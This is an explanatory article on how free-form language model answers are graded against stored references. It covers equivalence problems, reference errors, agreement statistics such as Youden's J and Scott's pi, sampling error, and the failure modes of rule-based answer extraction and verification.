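# Grading free-form language model answers against references, and how grading errors limit efficient evaluation

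## What it means to grade a free-form answer

Free-form grading means deciding whether an answer that a language model wrote in its own words is correct. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers, and report a model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it gets right. Calculating accuracy requires hundreds or thousands of these decisions, one for each question. The grader that makes them can be a person, a short program that compares text, or another language model.

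Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty of grading free-form answers by using multiple choice, where a program only has to compare one letter with another. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge on which blind guessing earns 10%. A multiple-choice score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting the odd option. Asking the model to write its own answer removes that shortcut, but the answer is then harder to grade.

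Grading is relatively easy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One example, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer, which the benchmark stores as correct, is Wout Weghorst. A model might respond "Wout Weghorst", which matches the reference exactly, or "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game", which gives the same answer in a longer form. The response "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know the answer to that question" is a refusal.

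A person who has the reference can grade all four responses quickly. A program that checks whether the response and reference are identical strings fails the longer correct response. A program that searches for the reference anywhere inside the response passes it, but also passes "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which Wei and colleagues count as incorrect. The refusal is also awkward to grade, because it contains no false claim about the match. SimpleQA grades it as "not attempted", while a scheme with only two grades has to group it with the wrong answers.

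### The set of correct answers and its one stored member

Chandak and colleagues define grading in terms of sets. For a question Q, let A_Q be the set of all texts that correctly answer it. Grading a response R, which can be any finite text, means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q. This definition treats every response as either correct or incorrect, so it suits trivia and physics problems better than requests for poems.

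Nobody can write out A_Q in full, even for the Weghorst question, because too many sentences give his name as the answer. Wei and colleagues tried to keep the set small by requiring each question to have a single, indisputable answer. They couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because Chicago and the law firm are both correct, so the question had to ask for the city or the company. Even under this rule, a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

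A benchmark therefore usually stores one member of A_Q, call it a, and the grader tests something other than membership: whether R is equivalent to a, given Q. The last two words matter. "San Francisco" is a fair match for "San Francisco, California" when the question asks in which city a company has its headquarters, and might not be if the question asked for city and state. (Equivalence can concern wording, units, precision or level of detail, and each raises its own difficulties.)

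Checking whether a response is equivalent to the stored answer gives the same result as checking whether it belongs to A_Q only if the stored answer is correct and every other correct answer is equivalent to it. Some SimpleQA questions don't meet these conditions, despite the care that went into the benchmark. When Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, they found real faults in the data for 2.8% of them. One question was about the year in which the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015. A response with the year that isn't stored belongs to A_Q but fails the comparison.

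The same problem is more common with numeric answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned subset of the benchmark, added acceptable ranges to numeric references, so that each explicitly covers a set of answers. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the original reference was 8,282, and the revised one also accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response of 8,333, which failed under the older grading instructions, then passed.

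Some questions have several distinct correct answers, so a single reference is not enough to grade them. Chandak and colleagues mention tasks that ask for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) with some property, such as containing a cycle. A triangle and a square are both correct but aren't rewordings of each other, so a grader does better to check for the cycle directly. When they compared automatic graders with people, they used only questions that both annotators thought were specific enough and had a unique answer. That left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Their results on matching against a reference may not apply to other kinds of questions.

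### True and recorded grades

Every response has a true grade, which is whether it is correct, and a recorded grade, which is what the grader wrote down. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and treats human judgment as the truth, assuming that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. The table below shows both grades for an invented batch of 100 responses, 60 of them truly correct. The grader rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, the rates the paper uses as an illustration.

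| | Recorded correct | Recorded incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly correct** | 54 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) | 60 |
| **Truly incorrect** | 12 false positives (FP) | 28 true negatives (TN) | 40 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the grader records as correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it records as incorrect:

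sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 54 / 60 = 0.9

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 28 / 40 = 0.7

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, joins them in one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.6

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that marks every answer correct has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. A grader that flips a coin also has a J of 0. A negative J means the grader is so systematically wrong that reversing its verdicts would raise its J.

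Both rates are calculated within a row of the table, so they do not depend on how many responses are correct, while rates calculated within a column do. In the 1,000-question check of SimpleQA, the automatic grader marked 56 of the human answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read those 56 and found that 15 were correct, so more than a quarter of the rejections were mistakes. But if all 944 acceptances were right, as they assumed, the grader accepted 944 of 959 correct answers, a sensitivity above 98%. The share of mistaken rejections is high mainly because so few of the answers were actually wrong.

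*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader multiplies the true difference between two models by J. With a J of 0.6, a true lead of 10 points appears on average as a lead of 6. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models, but its specificity could be lower on a model whose wrong answers sound more plausible. Grading errors also shift the score of a single model. In the table, the recorded accuracy is 66% and the true accuracy is 60%.

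### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to judge a grader is to count how often its grade matches the true one, which in the table is 82 times in 100. This measure can overstate a grader's ability when one grade is much more common than the other. Chandak and colleagues point out that if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that always records "correct" reaches 70% agreement without reading any answers. Guessing also inflates agreement. A grader that can assess only 60% of responses and guesses "correct" or "incorrect" at random for the rest will agree with the truth about 80% of the time.

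Raw agreement can favour the less useful of two graders. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a content policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B agrees with the truth more often (89.5% against 84.7%) because most responses are harmless and B raises fewer false alarms on them. But B's J, the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless responses flagged, is only 0.49, against 0.61 for A. Measured differences between models' violation rates therefore shrink more when B is the grader.

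Choosing the judge with the highest J can also fail. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is J on another scale, so it orders judges identically. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 contests among three judges and found that the judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked models best 75% of the time, against 67.5% for the judge with the highest raw agreement. The simulated judges' error rates ranged from 0 to 1, so the advantage could be larger or smaller among realistic graders.

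A different remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Scott's pi does this:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If m is the average of the shares of responses that the two graders mark correct, then P_e = m² + (1 − m)². In the table the shares are 0.60 and 0.66, so m is 0.63, P_e is about 0.53, and pi is 0.61. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The grader that always records "correct" for a 70%-accurate model scores about −0.18.

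The better-known Cohen's kappa has the same form but computes chance agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" marks. At a fixed level of observed agreement, kappa therefore rises as the automatic grader's share moves further from the human grader's. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi for this reason, since the overall share of correct marks is what a benchmark reports.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows that raw agreement can overstate how well a grader matches people. In the study, eleven language models and two string-matching rules graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One grader, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of responses, but its pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96. The recorded accuracy on a set of responses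 can differ from the true accuracy by as much as the share of disagreements. An agreement rate of 90% therefore guarantees only that the score is within 10 points of the truth, and competing models often differ by less than that.

One weakness of pi is that it depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, a criticism Collot and colleagues make of agreement measures in general. Suppose the grader from the table, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades a stronger model that answers 95% of questions correctly. Raw agreement rises from 82% to 89%, while pi falls from 0.61 to about 0.33. J stays at 0.6, as it should, because the grader has not changed. A grader's pi on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its pi on another, and two published values are comparable only when the responses behind them have a similar mix of right and wrong.

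### Accuracy, samples and the standard error

Careful grading is expensive, so evaluators often grade only some of the questions and estimate the rest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite pool of N questions. The target is the accuracy on the pool, which is the number of truly correct responses divided by N. If the graded sample is drawn uniformly at random, the natural estimate is the share of correct responses in the sample.

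Another draw would have given another estimate. Imagine repeating the draw many times. Bias is the average of the estimates minus the pool accuracy. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the pool accuracy itself, and it combines the other two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If an estimate is 3 points too high on average and has a standard deviation of 4 points, its mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, which means a typical error of 5 points. Uniform random sampling has no bias, but averaging the grades on only the hard questions would be heavily biased. To measure the mean squared error, Liu and colleagues simulate 3,000 draws from pools in which they have the true answer to every question, then average the squared errors.

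Outside such experiments, an evaluator has only one sample and must calculate the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct responses among n questions. With 65% correct on 100 questions, this is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.048, or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 56% to 74%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

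The formula treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, which is appropriate for estimating a model's general skill. It overstates the uncertainty about accuracy on a finite pool, because each graded question leaves less of the pool unknown. Grading 100 questions from a pool of 198, the size of GPQA-Diamond, would give a standard error of about 3.4 points, and grading all 198 would reduce it to zero.

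Some of the variance in an estimate of a model's general skill arises because the model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In an example from Miller, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, this accounts for two thirds of the variance, and averaging over repeated attempts can remove it. An estimate of how a fixed set of responses did has no variance of this kind, because each true grade belongs to one particular response.

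All these formulas assume the grades are correct. Suppose a model's accuracy on a large pool is 65%, a random sample of 100 responses happens to contain 61 correct ones, and the grader from the table marks about 67 of the 100 as correct. The reported accuracy is only about 2 points too high because two errors partly cancel. Wrong grades add about 6 points, which is grading error, and an unrepresentative sample subtracts 4, which is estimator error. In another sample, the two might add up instead. A larger sample reduces estimator error but not grading error, which would remain even if the evaluator graded every question in the pool.

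## When two answers count as the same

Some grading errors come from careless graders, but others arise because it is unclear which answers should count as the same. Many graders convert the response and the reference to canonical answers, each a single standard form for all equivalent wordings, and compare those. For example, "Wout Weghorst scored in that game" becomes "Wout Weghorst". Choosing the standard form can be difficult even for a careful person with plenty of time.

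### Names, detail and numbers

Human graders rarely struggle with paraphrases, but aliases need more thought. "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" name the same man, so either correctly answers "Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" If the question asks for the author's real name, only "Samuel Clemens" is correct.

Two answers can also be true at different levels of detail. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the skateboarder Tony Hawk, whose birthplace can be described as San Diego, as California or as the United States. The question "Where was Tony Hawk born?" doesn't specify which level of detail the questioner wants. Chandak and colleagues required a response to contain at least as much information as the reference. Under this rule, "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the other way round. Comparing canonical answers cannot reproduce the rule, because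 two answers either share a canonical form or don't, regardless of which is the reference. The rule also doesn't check whether the extra detail is correct, so "Labrador" would match "dog" even if the dog was a poodle.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give coarser answers less credit instead of rejecting them. They list the reference answers from finest to coarsest and count a response as accurate if it matches any of them. They score informativeness separately as exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the finest matching answer. With λ = 0.7, San Diego scores 1, California about 0.5 and the United States about 0.25. The evaluator has to choose λ, and so has to judge how informative a state is when the finest answer is a city.

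Mismatches in detail are modestly associated with failure. Across 16,689 questions from four benchmarks, Ellinger and colleagues found a wider gap in detail between response and reference when the response was wrong or a refusal. When one failed and one correct response were picked at random, the failed one had the wider gap about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Refusals may account for some of this association, since they tend to be general statements.

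Numerical answers can be hard to compare too, because questions often leave the required precision unstated. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but its stricter rule for MATH, a set of competition problems, treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Haas and colleagues list a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference is 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. When an automatic grader repeatedly marked approximately correct responses like this one, it often gave the same response different grades.

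Adding acceptable ranges to the numeric references raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Haas and colleagues had to set each range separately because a single tolerance would not suit every question. Chandak and colleagues allowed numeric answers a relative error of up to 1%, which is reasonable for most physics problems. But another of the benchmark's questions is about the longitude of Lilongwe, where a 1% error is about 36 kilometres, and the range that Haas and colleagues accept is less than 5 kilometres wide. For a question whose answer is the year 2015, the 1% rule would accept 1996. If the reference is zero, the rule rejects every other number, however small.

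### Questions with more than one answer

A list can be correct without matching the reference. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells (the cells of animals, plants and fungi) are missing from bacteria. The reference lists six, including mitochondria and the nuclear membrane. Their order doesn't matter, although it would if the question asked for the stages of cell division. A response that lists five of the six and adds lysosomes, which bacteria also lack, is biologically correct but fails under the rule that a response must cover everything in the reference.

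Other questions have several distinct answers because they leave something out. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Adding the year would leave one correct answer, but a grader has to grade answers to the question as written. If the benchmark stores only Holloway, a model that answers "Scarlett Johansson" loses the point even though its answer is correct for the 2016 film.

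A stored answer can also become wrong over time. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a benchmark that still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. They searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, and between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer agreed with the search results in July 2025. These figures are approximate, because the search results were right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked. The effect on scores can still be large. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

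Finally, some multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked answers, lists warning signs, including the phrases "which of the following" and "EXCEPT", and requests for the option that "best describes" something. "Best describes" questions are the hardest to spot because they still read naturally without the options. A model may give a better description than any of the original options and still fail to match the reference.

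### Similarity, matching and checking

A fixed similarity score cannot handle all these cases. It compares two texts and accepts the response if their similarity is above a cutoff, so it always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that 1 + 3.14 is an acceptable match for 1 + π in an applied problem but not in one that requires an exact answer. Any cutoff will therefore give the wrong verdict on one of the two problems.

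The best cutoff is also hard to find. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) tested a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. On one model's answers to trivia questions, this score was among the good graders with a cutoff of 0.1 but only middling with a cutoff of 0.3.

Giving the grader the question as well as the two answers removes the contradiction, but checking a response directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. In the earlier example, the answer must be a graph that contains a cycle. The grader can check this by following the lines and seeing whether they lead back to a point already visited. Comparing the model's graph with a stored one is harder, because the grader has to work out whether relabelling the points can turn one into the other. Ten points can be relabelled in more than 3.6 million ways, and although good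 algorithms avoid trying them all, the comparison takes some care.

Matching would also need a very long list of references, since about a thousand structurally different graphs have seven points and at least one cycle. For a difficult physics problem, matching is easier because the grader only has to compare two numbers, while checking the response without a reference may mean solving the problem.

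### The cost of keeping only clear questions

Chandak and colleagues avoided most of these ambiguities by removing the questions that caused them. They had a language model rate how well each of about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions could be answered without its options, and kept the 5,500 that rated high enough. They then sampled 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of them judged whether each question was specific enough and had a unique answer; 493 passed. For GPQA-Diamond, they skipped the model's filter and manually removed just over a third of the questions.

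The number of questions lost depends on the filter. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports a different two-step procedure that kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The gap between 5,500 and 7,130 suggests that whether a question can be answered without its options is partly a matter of judgment.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Questions in engineering, physics and chemistry often have numeric answers and survived more easily, while the number in law, psychology and history fell significantly. A score on the remaining questions therefore measures how well a model answers specific questions with one correct answer, mostly in science and mathematics. A model that answers 80% of science questions and 60% of law questions correctly would score 70% on an even mix of the two, but 76% if science made up four fifths of the test.

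For this reason, a free-form score on the filtered set is not comparable with a published multiple-choice score on the full benchmark. Chandak and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same filtered questions for both formats, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% when they removed the options. The choice of questions also affected rankings. On all of MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the rankings when the format changed from multiple choice to free-form, but not on the filtered set. The unfiltered ranking is hard to interpret, though, because it is based partly on questions that no model could answer as intended.

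### Errors in the reference answers

Even a clear question can have a wrong reference answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects. Experts approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain because they could not settle them. Some revisions do not affect grading because the only errors were in the worked solution.

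The corrections raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or reference had been wrong. On those items, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and overtook Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 19% to 49%. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini's lead fell from about 7 points to 5.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The reviewers used answers from several leading models to help find suspicious items, although experts made the final decisions. Reviewers would have been less likely to notice a wrong reference that matched the models' answers, and correcting it would have lowered the models' scores.

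Some corrections also involve interpretation. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question is what the acceptance rate would be if both were the same model. The original reference answer was "less than 1", because hardware rounding differences can make two runs disagree slightly. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer who had measured a real system might have defended the original.

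Expert review on this scale is expensive, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use item response theory to choose which items to review first. The method uses many models' results to estimate each model's ability and, for each question, how the chance of matching the stored answer changes with ability. Land and Bikel flag a question when the results fit better with that chance falling as ability increases than with it rising.

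They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. All the items were multiple-choice questions or comparisons between responses. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgments by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so an error that strong models share could be counted as a benchmark error. Some of the mistakes came from mechanical labelling rules, and others had been carried over unnoticed from older datasets.

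The method needs only a record of which model got which question right, so it could work on free-form benchmarks too. But on those benchmarks, a question might be flagged even though its reference is correct, because the grader rejects the form in which stronger models tend to write the answer. Someone would have to read the responses to find out whether the error is in the reference or the grader.

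Wrong references can also raise a score. One reward model, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with the flagged labels on 78% of comparison items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

### When people disagree

People do not always agree on the true grade of a response. Ilia and Aziz had two people grade the same model's answers to 100 trivia questions and 100 deliberately ambiguous ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 on the trivia questions and 0.75 on the ambiguous ones. If each person had marked half the answers in each set correct, they would have disagreed on about 6 of the trivia questions and 12 or 13 of the ambiguous ones. Filtering out unclear questions reduces such disagreement but does not eliminate it. Chandak and colleagues' two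 annotators still disagreed on some questions that both considered clear, and the accuracies they recorded differed more on MMLU-Pro, where the questions are more subjective.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people's ratings vary. People may interpret the task differently, make mistakes, or think two ratings are reasonable but have to pick one. The third reason can change a majority verdict even when nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose 40% of graders think "California" is a correct answer, 20% think it is incorrect, and 40% think either grade is reasonable. If that last group gives the benefit of the doubt, 80% of graders will mark the answer correct, but only 40% will if that group is strict.

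Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people select every rating they find reasonable. In a test on toxic comments, the automatic judge chosen the usual way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is more subjective than most factual questions, so the gap may be smaller for factual grading.

Disagreement between human graders also limits how well an automatic grader can appear to perform. If two people disagree on 12% of responses, a program that copied the first person's grades perfectly would appear to make errors on 12% of responses when scored against the second person's grades.

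## Extracting and comparing answers by rule

A rule-based grader is a program that grades responses by fixed rules, without a language model. Researchers who use such programs to train models call them verifiers. The evaluator tells the tested model how to present its answer. The program then finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form, compares it with the reference and records a grade. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same grade, but it may mark a response incorrect even when people agree that it is correct.

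Two responses from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), which graded 36 models on 15 tasks, show how each step works. One answers a mathematics problem about a triangle ABC with sides of 6, 8 and 10. The problem is to find the square of AD, where AD bisects the angle at A, and the reference is 45. Falcon-3 7B worked through the problem and ended with "Final answer:" and 45 inside a box command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.

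The factual question follows a passage about psychological identity and asks "What is the ISA?" The reference is "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B wrote "The ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis, is a methodology developed by Weinreich" and continued for another 33 words. The rules marked both responses wrong, although both are correct.

### Asking for a format and finding the answer

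Each prompt included an instruction to end the response with "Final answer: X". Falcon followed it, but Llama did not, so Llama's response failed before the program compared it with the reference.

A stricter instruction can make the model itself perform worse. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to write only the final answer, average accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer work through the problem first. Even the milder instruction lowered accuracy on reading questions, where it asked for an exact phrase from the passage. On CoQA, the source of the ISA question, accuracy was 76.5% with the instruction and 86.7% without it. A language model graded the responses in these comparisons, so the differences don't come from failed extraction.

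The model also needs enough room to finish its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per GSM8K answer. The limit cut off 59% of the responses, and recorded accuracy was 52%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, recorded accuracy was 93%.

Many programs find the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern for text. The pattern for "Final answer:" returns everything that follows the phrase. It returns the 45 together with its box from Falcon's response, and nothing from Llama's. Another common rule takes the last number in the response. That works for Falcon's, but if the model had added that AD is therefore about 6.7, the rule would have returned 6.7.

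The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. Verma scored the same 1,319 stored GSM8K responses three ways. Taking the last number gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that matched answer-like phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, compared extraction rules with a GPT-5 grader on Korean college entrance exam questions whose answers are whole numbers. Comparing whole numbers is trivial, so almost any disagreement came from extraction. The rules were most reliable when the response contained a boxed answer or consisted of the answer alone, where the results differed from GPT-5's on only 20 of 44,982 responses. When the rules had to take a number from an answer-like phrase or the last line, the results differed on 463 of about 25,400 responses, typically because the rules had extracted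 an intermediate result. The rules found no answer in another 26% of all responses.

Current benchmarks still use conflicting rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines tests of cybersecurity knowledge, some of which ask for a CVSS vector, a standard code for the severity of a software flaw. One benchmark's rule searches only the final answer line, while another's takes the last vector anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one found a vector. On a multiple-choice test, one model scored 0.3% when its response had to match the correct letter exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with that letter. The second score is probably closer to the model's true accuracy, although that rule would also accept a response that began with the right letter and then changed to another.

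Extraction can work well when the answers are short and the rules suit the models. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), one author read 1,280 responses, many of them from multiple-choice tests, and found that the extraction program had misread only 17. The program had marked nearly all of the 1,280 as wrong or unreadable, so the check gives little evidence of how often it accepted wrong answers.

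### Normalising the answer

Normalising removes differences that shouldn't affect the grade, such as those in capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and typesetting commands. The program needed to reduce Falcon's response to 45 by removing the box and the symbols around it, but it left some of that formatting in, which prevented a match.

Removing too much from an answer can also cause grading errors. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the Qwen2.5 mathematical verifier turned a boxed a² into a. A program that drops the exponent only from the response rejects a correct answer, and one that drops it from both the response and the reference can accept a³ when the answer is a².

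The reference needs to be formatted like the response. He and colleagues settled on Math-Verify, an open-source library that reads LaTeX and tests whether two expressions are equal. They found that it could change a reference passed as bare text, so they put the reference inside a box command, as models do with their answers, a step they call crucial. Their program first checks whether the parsed response and the reference are identical strings, and runs the mathematical comparison only if they aren't. The program can still fail on unusual formatting and on questions with several answers.

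Normalising wouldn't make the ISA response match the reference either, even if Llama had followed the instruction and ended with "Final answer: Identity Structure Analysis". Lowercasing and removing punctuation would turn the extracted answer into "identity structure analysis" and the reference into "identity structure analysis isa", which still differ by one word.

### Comparing the two answers

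Exact match accepts only identical strings, so it would reject that shortened ISA answer. Token overlap gives partial credit for shared words. The usual version, called F1, is:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in response + words in reference)

The shortened answer has three words, all of which appear in the four-word reference, so its F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. A grader with a cutoff of 0.5 would accept it. But Llama's actual response has 42 words after the program removes "a" and "the", so its F1 is 8/46, or 0.17, and the grader would reject it. The grader would also accept the wrong answer "Identity Structure Theory", which has an F1 of 4/7, or 0.57.

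Exact match and token overlap suited older question-answering systems, which copied a short phrase from a passage. They work badly for current models, which tend to answer in sentences. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ROUGE-L, an overlap measure that accounts for word order, on four reading benchmarks from 2018 and 2019. Its grades agreed with those of a large language model on only 67% to 77% of responses. The large model's grades matched people's on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on these benchmarks but still lost 29 points because its answers were wordier than the references.

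Better extraction would therefore have helped little. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sent only the responses that the rules could not parse to a small trained grader, agreement on the reading tasks rose from 73.0% to 75.2%. When the trained grader handled every response, agreement was 89.2%. That figure may be inflated, because the grader was trained on grades from the same large model that agreement was measured against. Graders that use language models have largely replaced word overlap for factual answers, but rules remain common in mathematics.

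For numbers, the program can convert both answers to decimals and allow a small difference. It then correctly accepts 45.0 for the triangle problem. With a tolerance of 1%, it also accepts 45.3, which could only come from a miscalculation.

Symbolic comparison avoids this by subtracting one expression from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero. If Falcon had stopped at 60 × 3/4, a symbolic grader would have matched it to 45.

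The method works only if the program can parse the notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the reference is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, meaning the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. A model wrote the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the grader rejected it. In another example, the reference angle is π/4 and the model answered 45°. The two are equal, but a program that drops the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785.

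Finally, the program records a grade, even if an earlier step failed. Most programs record "incorrect" when they find no answer, so Llama's response counts as a factual error even though its only fault was a missing phrase. A program can also fail to return any grade. He and colleagues rejected the PRIME verifier, another mathematical grader, because it sometimes stalled.

### Why most errors are rejections

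A correct response is marked correct only if every step handles it properly. If each of four steps correctly handles 97% of the correct answers that reach it, about 89% get through all four. A wrong response is marked correct only if its answer ends up matching the reference, which rarely happens by accident when there are many possible answers. Rule-based graders therefore tend to have high specificity and lower sensitivity.

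Rules can accept wrong answers when they match too loosely. For example, a substring search for 45 accepts 145. A rule may also extract a number that isn't the response's final answer but happens to equal the reference, especially if the reference is a small whole number that appears in the working. In Park and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 rejected 132 responses that the rules had accepted and accepted 351 that the rules had rejected. If GPT-5 was right in all these cases, more than a quarter of the rules' errors were wrong acceptances.

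Multiple choice is another exception, because a misread letter has a reasonable chance of being the correct one. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points higher on GPQA when graded by the rules than when graded by the large language model.

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for three mathematical verifiers. They took problems from four datasets used to train models in mathematics and from WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as physics and finance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered the problems, and GPT-4o's grades served as the ground truth. Two people checked 1,000 of those grades, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.93. The table shows recall, also called sensitivity.

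| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, which probably explains most of VERL's lower recall. But all three did worse on the harder problems in Skywork-OR1, and much worse outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best rejected 42% of the correct answers.

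Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 0.98 throughout and rounded to 1 for both VERL and Qwen-Math on every dataset. High precision doesn't guarantee equally high specificity. If 800 of 1,000 responses were correct and Math-Verify had the same precision (0.988) and recall (0.877) as on Skywork-OR1, it would reject about 98 correct responses and accept about 9 of the 200 wrong ones. Its specificity would be about 96%, which is still good but lower than its precision of almost 99%.

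In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether rejected answers were actually wrong. They had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematical problems four times, and graded the responses with the PRIME verifier. The verifier rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then regraded these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 and found only one that was wrong.

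The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote more than a million responses, so the mistaken rejections Xu and colleagues found make up less than 9% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because they counted a rejection as mistaken only when both language models accepted the response.

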